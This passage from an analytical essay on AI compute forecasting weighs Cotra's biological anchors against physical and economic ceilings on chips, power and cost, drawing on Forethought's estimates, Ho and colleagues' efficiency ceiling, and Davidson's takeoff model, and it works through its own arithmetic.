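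The cap from Landauer's bound is far too high to use in Karnofsky's bounding argument, and the ceilings on chips weaken part of his case. The long-horizon and evolution anchors become affordable this century only if algorithms improve by a factor of thousands to millions, or if engineers move beyond the present type of chip. His claim was conditional on continued improvement, but the table shows how much it depends on that condition.

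A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, had objected on similar grounds that the report rested essentially on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue indefinitely. Any requirement becomes affordable if chips improve for long enough. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* answers that AI seems on track to arrive before chips stop improving. Nostalgebraist was largely right about the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which together hold a quarter of the probability, because their dates depend on how far chips can improve. The present type of chip is enough for the other four anchors, which need at most a 30-fold gain from algorithms since 2020, and that gain has probably already happened.

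Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint, made years later, was about how people choose the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each number he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start from intuition and choose the parameters to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part. A physical cap is one of the few inputs that don't depend on intuition. But the 7e21 FLOP/s that physics allows for the brain is seven million times the 1e15 that Cotra chose, and forecasters still have to use judgment to pick a number within that range or below it.

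## Physical ceilings on future chips and power

The anchors are estimates of how much computation transformative AI will need. Whether anyone can get that much depends on how many chips the world makes, how efficient those chips are, how much power they receive and how well software uses them. In a 2025 note, Forethought estimated how far each of these could grow before reaching physical limits.

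Forethought studied the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress accelerates. AI could write better software, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips, and each improvement would speed up the next. In simple models, progress goes to infinity, so it matters where real progress would have to stop. The estimates of that stopping point leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other human limits, and they give no dates.

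### Adding up the room for growth

The gains from software, chip efficiency and power multiply, so Forethought adds up their orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 OOM | A forecast of GPT-6's training run, a human lifetime of learning, and a guess at how far software could surpass the brain |
| Better chips of the present type | about 2 OOM | The ceiling estimated by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu |
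| Chips close to Landauer's bound | about 6 OOM in total | 10 erased bits per FLOP, and 1e13 FLOP/J today |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | about 5 OOM | A 100-fold larger share of electricity for AI, and 3,000 times more energy from sunlight |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 OOM more | A further billionfold increase in energy |

Software alone therefore gives 12 orders of magnitude, and software with better chips gives 18. Adding more chips brings the total to 23 on Earth, or 32 using the Sun's entire power output.

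Forethought estimates that software could improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Like Cotra, it starts from the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. It assumes that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which gives a training run of 1e29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than the lifetime. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, and evolution was a blind search under biological constraints.

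The forecast for GPT-6's training compute now looks too high, or at least premature. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the largest published estimate for any training run up to 2026 is about 5e26 FLOP. Using that figure reduces the gap to a human lifetime from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint from 12 to about 9.7 (own arithmetic).

The 1e24 FLOP figure is also uncertain, because it assumes a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s. Values from the middle of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would make the gap to a 1e29 run 3 to 7 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). The gap also measures waste only if a FLOP in GPT-6 is as useful as a FLOP in a brain, and Forethought grants that it could be more or less useful. A model trained on far more text than any person could read has presumably gained something from the extra computation.

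**Chips.** The figure for chips close to Landauer's bound is the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude discussed earlier, rounded down. Comparing 8-bit chips with the 8-bit cap would widen the gap only to 6.8. The assumption of 10 erased bits per FLOP matters more, since using the number of bits that ordinary multipliers erase would shrink the gap to 5.2 (own arithmetic).

**Power.** When Forethought wrote, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI used 10% to 20% of that, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. Forethought supposes AI's share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would raise the power available to AI about 300,000-fold, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

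The figure of 3,000 is extreme. If it applies to all the energy people use, it comes to about 4.8e16 watts, over a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it applies only to electricity, it comes to about 6% of that sunlight, and collecting that much would still require covering roughly half the planet's surface, oceans included, with ordinary solar panels (own arithmetic). The estimate also assumes that factories could make enough chips to use the power.

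Even so, the physical limits are very far away. AI used about 3.5 to 11 gigawatts in early 2025. At 3e19 FLOP/J, 300,000 times that much power would supply the 1e41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor in two to five weeks (own arithmetic). Forecasters who want to rule out part of Cotra's range this century therefore have to rely on the cost and speed of construction rather than on physical limits.

### From joules to dollars

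Ho and colleagues point out that a ceiling on FLOP/J is also a ceiling on how much computation a dollar can buy, however cheap chips become, as long as electricity stays expensive. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6e7 joules. So

maximum FLOP per dollar = 3.6e7 × FLOP/J.

The table applies this formula to the chips and ceilings discussed earlier (own arithmetic).

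| Chip | FLOP/J | Maximum FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 2.3e12 | 8e19 |
| Ho ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 1e22 |
| Ho ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7e15 | 1.7e23 |
| Landauer cap, 8-bit | 3e19 | 1e27 |

Today's buyers get far less computation per dollar than this because they mostly pay for hardware. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000. At its peak rate, it would perform about 1.6e23 FLOP in that time, or 5e18 per dollar.

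A future chip that reached the 16-bit ceiling but still cost $30,000 and drew 700 watts would deliver about 1e21 FLOP per dollar, a tenth of what the electricity limit allows. FLOP per dollar could approach 1e22 only if chips became almost free. GPUs draw only about 40% of a data centre's power, with the rest going to cooling and other equipment, which lowers the electricity limit from 1e22 to 4e21 (all own arithmetic). Cheaper electricity would raise the limit in proportion.

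Cotra's model allows much lower prices than this. A dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025, the price halves every two and a half years, and it stops falling at 1e24 FLOP per dollar. With electricity at 10 cents per kWh, selling computation at that final price would require chips that perform 2.8e16 FLOP/J, about 100 times the Ho ceiling at 16 bits and 6 times the ceiling at 4 bits. Reaching her price limit would therefore require either a new kind of chip or far cheaper electricity (own arithmetic).

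This affects only the later part of her forecast. At her rate of price decline, prices would reach 1e21 FLOP per dollar, the figure for a chip that costs as much per watt as an H100, around 2053. They would reach the 16-bit electricity limit around 2061, nine years after her median date for transformative AI. By 2100, her largest budget, about $2 trillion, would buy roughly 2e34 FLOP at the electricity limit. That is still enough for the long-horizon anchor after her full allowance for better algorithms, but not for the evolution anchor. The 3e35 FLOP given earlier for 2100 assumes that prices fall a millionfold from 2020, and the full 1e24 FLOP per dollar would buy about 2e36 (own arithmetic).

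The date also depends on how long prices take to halve. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this halving time and other inputs with median forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. If a dollar bought 7e17 FLOP in 2025 and prices then halved every 4.1 years, they would reach the electricity limit in about 2082 (own arithmetic).

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models hardware prices as depending on research rather than on time. He fits a growth model to past data and finds that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. His full *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a rental price of $1 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. At that price, a dollar buys 3.6e17 FLOP, and running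 a brain's worth of computation, taken as 1e15 FLOP/s, costs $10 an hour.

Electricity at the Ho ceiling would cost about 0.03 cents an hour for the same brain. The rental price is about 15 doublings away from this limit, which by Davidson's ratio would take only an eightfold increase in cumulative research spending (own arithmetic). Anyone who extends his ratio much beyond that has to include a physical limit in the model or assume a new type of chip.

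### What runs out first

Two trends determine how soon growth in AI reaches these limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. The energy efficiency of chips improves about 40% a year. If training runs don't get longer, the power they need therefore grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The table assumes that a single run uses all of Colossus 2 in 2026 and extends the trend. It also assumes that the chips receive 40% of the power and cost $30,000 per 700 watts, like the H100 (own arithmetic).

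| Year | Power for the largest run | Share of the world's electricity | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 GW | 0.03% | $16 billion |
| 2028 | 12 GW | 0.3% | $210 billion |
| 2029 | 43 GW | 1.2% | $740 billion |
| 2030 | 154 GW | 4% | $2.6 trillion |
| 2032 | 2,000 GW | 55% | $34 trillion |

Davidson's model caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. The trend passes that level between 2029 and 2030. A developer can use chips for several years and for more than one run, so the yearly cost is lower than the table suggests, but someone still has to pay for them up front.

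The world's supply of chips may end the trend slightly earlier. AI accounted for 3.5 to 11 gigawatts of power in early 2025. If that power kept pace with the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit computing capacity, after allowing for better efficiency, it would have reached about 9 to 27 gigawatts by September 2026. The largest data centre would then hold 4% to 11% of the world's AI chips, measured by power, and its share would have to nearly double each year to stay on the trend. A developer that could get at most a quarter of the world's chips would reach that limit between early 2028 and late 2029 (own arithmetic).

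This fits Davidson's account of how growth slows. In 2023 he thought the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could rise only by a factor of 10 to 100. By the estimate above, the remaining factor was already between 9 and 28 in 2026. Once the share can't rise, training runs can grow only as fast as the world's total computing capacity. He guesses that world spending on AI chips will double about every three years. If FLOP per dollar doubles equally fast, computation will grow about 1.6-fold a year, far below the present fivefold rate (own arithmetic).

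**Power.** A run that drew 154 gigawatts in 2030 would use three to four times as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in early 2025. Over a year it would use more than Japan does (own arithmetic). Building that many power stations and transmission lines in four years looks implausible, and continuing the trend for two more years would take more than half of the world's present electricity supply. So even a developer with unlimited money and chips would have to fall behind the trend around 2030.

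If chips improved on the B200's efficiency by 40% a year for five years, they would be about 5 times more efficient by 2030 and still about 24 times below the 16-bit Ho ceiling (own arithmetic). Landauer's bound would also still be distant. Efficiency gains would continue to help for years after limits on money, chips and power had slowed the growth of training runs.

**Memory.** A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk argued that memory would stop growth much sooner than any of these limits. Over 20 years, the speed of moving data to and from a chip's main memory had grown 30-fold, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. The essay assumed a six-month training run that spent about two and a half months moving data, and that this time could at most double. Computation could then grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would have put GPT-5 in 2040.

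That forecast failed within a couple of years. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's training at roughly 1e25 FLOP, and a run of 5e26 is already 50 times larger (own arithmetic). The forecast's weak point was the assumption that memory speed is fixed for a whole training run. Each chip has its own memory, so a developer who buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times the total memory speed, though sending data between chips remains difficult.

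According to Asterisk, the stacked memory that AI chips use cost up to $120 per gigabyte in 2023, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Heat limits how many layers manufacturers can stack, because warm memory loses its data faster and needs more frequent refreshing, which generates more heat.

**Smaller transistors.** The efficiency trend may weaken before 2030. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2022 industry road map in which the shrinking of chip features slows and stops around 2028. The reasons include thermal noise, random variation in the light that prints the circuits, and electrons tunnelling through barriers that should hold them. Asterisk reports a similar date, 2029, for when printing with light will stop getting finer.

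Manufacturers could still stack transistors in layers or design chips for one kind of calculation, as Google does. Stacking fits more transistors in the same area, but each operation still releases heat. Asterisk described a hypothetical GPU reaching hundreds of exaflops (more than 1e20 FLOP/s) by 2040. At the Ho ceiling, such a chip would draw at least 340 kilowatts with 16-bit numbers, or 21 kilowatts with 4-bit ones (own arithmetic). Physical limits can show that a forecast for one chip is impossible even when they do little to constrain the total across all chips.

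The ceiling would also be lower if chip features stopped shrinking early. Ho and colleagues allow for wires as short as 12.5 nanometres, far shorter than the road map's transistors would allow. If the wires stayed at 190 nanometres, the top of their range, the model's midpoint would fall by a factor of about 2.5, and the room for improvement over a B200 would fall from 130-fold to about 50-fold (own arithmetic).

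### If AI designs the chips

The thermodynamic limits look remote if chip research continues at its past steady pace. Davidson's model drops that assumption by having AI do a growing share of the research.

If AI took over half of the tasks in chip research, people could concentrate on the other half, and output would at least double. With very many AI researchers, output could grow as much as eightfold. The remaining human tasks and equipment both limit the gain. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers, working with today's laboratories, would make hardware research about 100 times faster.

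In his median simulation results, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years a decade before AI could automate all cognitive work. It falls to 2.7 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two left, and 0.3 years with one left. That adds up to roughly nine doublings in the final decade, a 500-fold gain.

His median date for full automation is 2043. If FLOP per dollar starts at the level implied by the A100's 2023 rental price and doubles every three years until 2033, that final decade would bring it to about 2e21. If it then doubled every 0.3 years, it would reach the 16-bit electricity limit about nine months later (own arithmetic). So the ceiling hardly matters to Cotra's median date, but it would matter a great deal to forecasts of the years after full automation, because without it the same growth would soon produce prices that no chip of the present type could deliver.

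Several things could slow this down. New designs need physical experiments, and factories take time to build or upgrade, both of which Davidson lists as possible bottlenecks. Better designs also wouldn't improve the millions of chips already installed. On the other hand, AI researchers might develop reversible or analog chips, to which the Ho ceiling would not apply. The limit would then lie between the Ho ceiling and Forethought's Landauer cap, or beyond the cap. The ceiling and the cap differ by five orders of magnitude at 16 bits and four at 4 bits (own arithmetic).

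Davidson's forecast also doesn't rely on better chips alone. He estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about four orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The Ho ceiling leaves room for about two of those four at 16 bits, and better software and larger budgets could supply the rest. Once AI can do all cognitive work, he expects it to improve its own software enough to far surpass people within a year, mostly on existing chips. A ceiling on FLOP/J would not prevent that. The relevant limit would be the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for software improvement, which depends on the efficiency of learning and hardly at all on thermodynamics.
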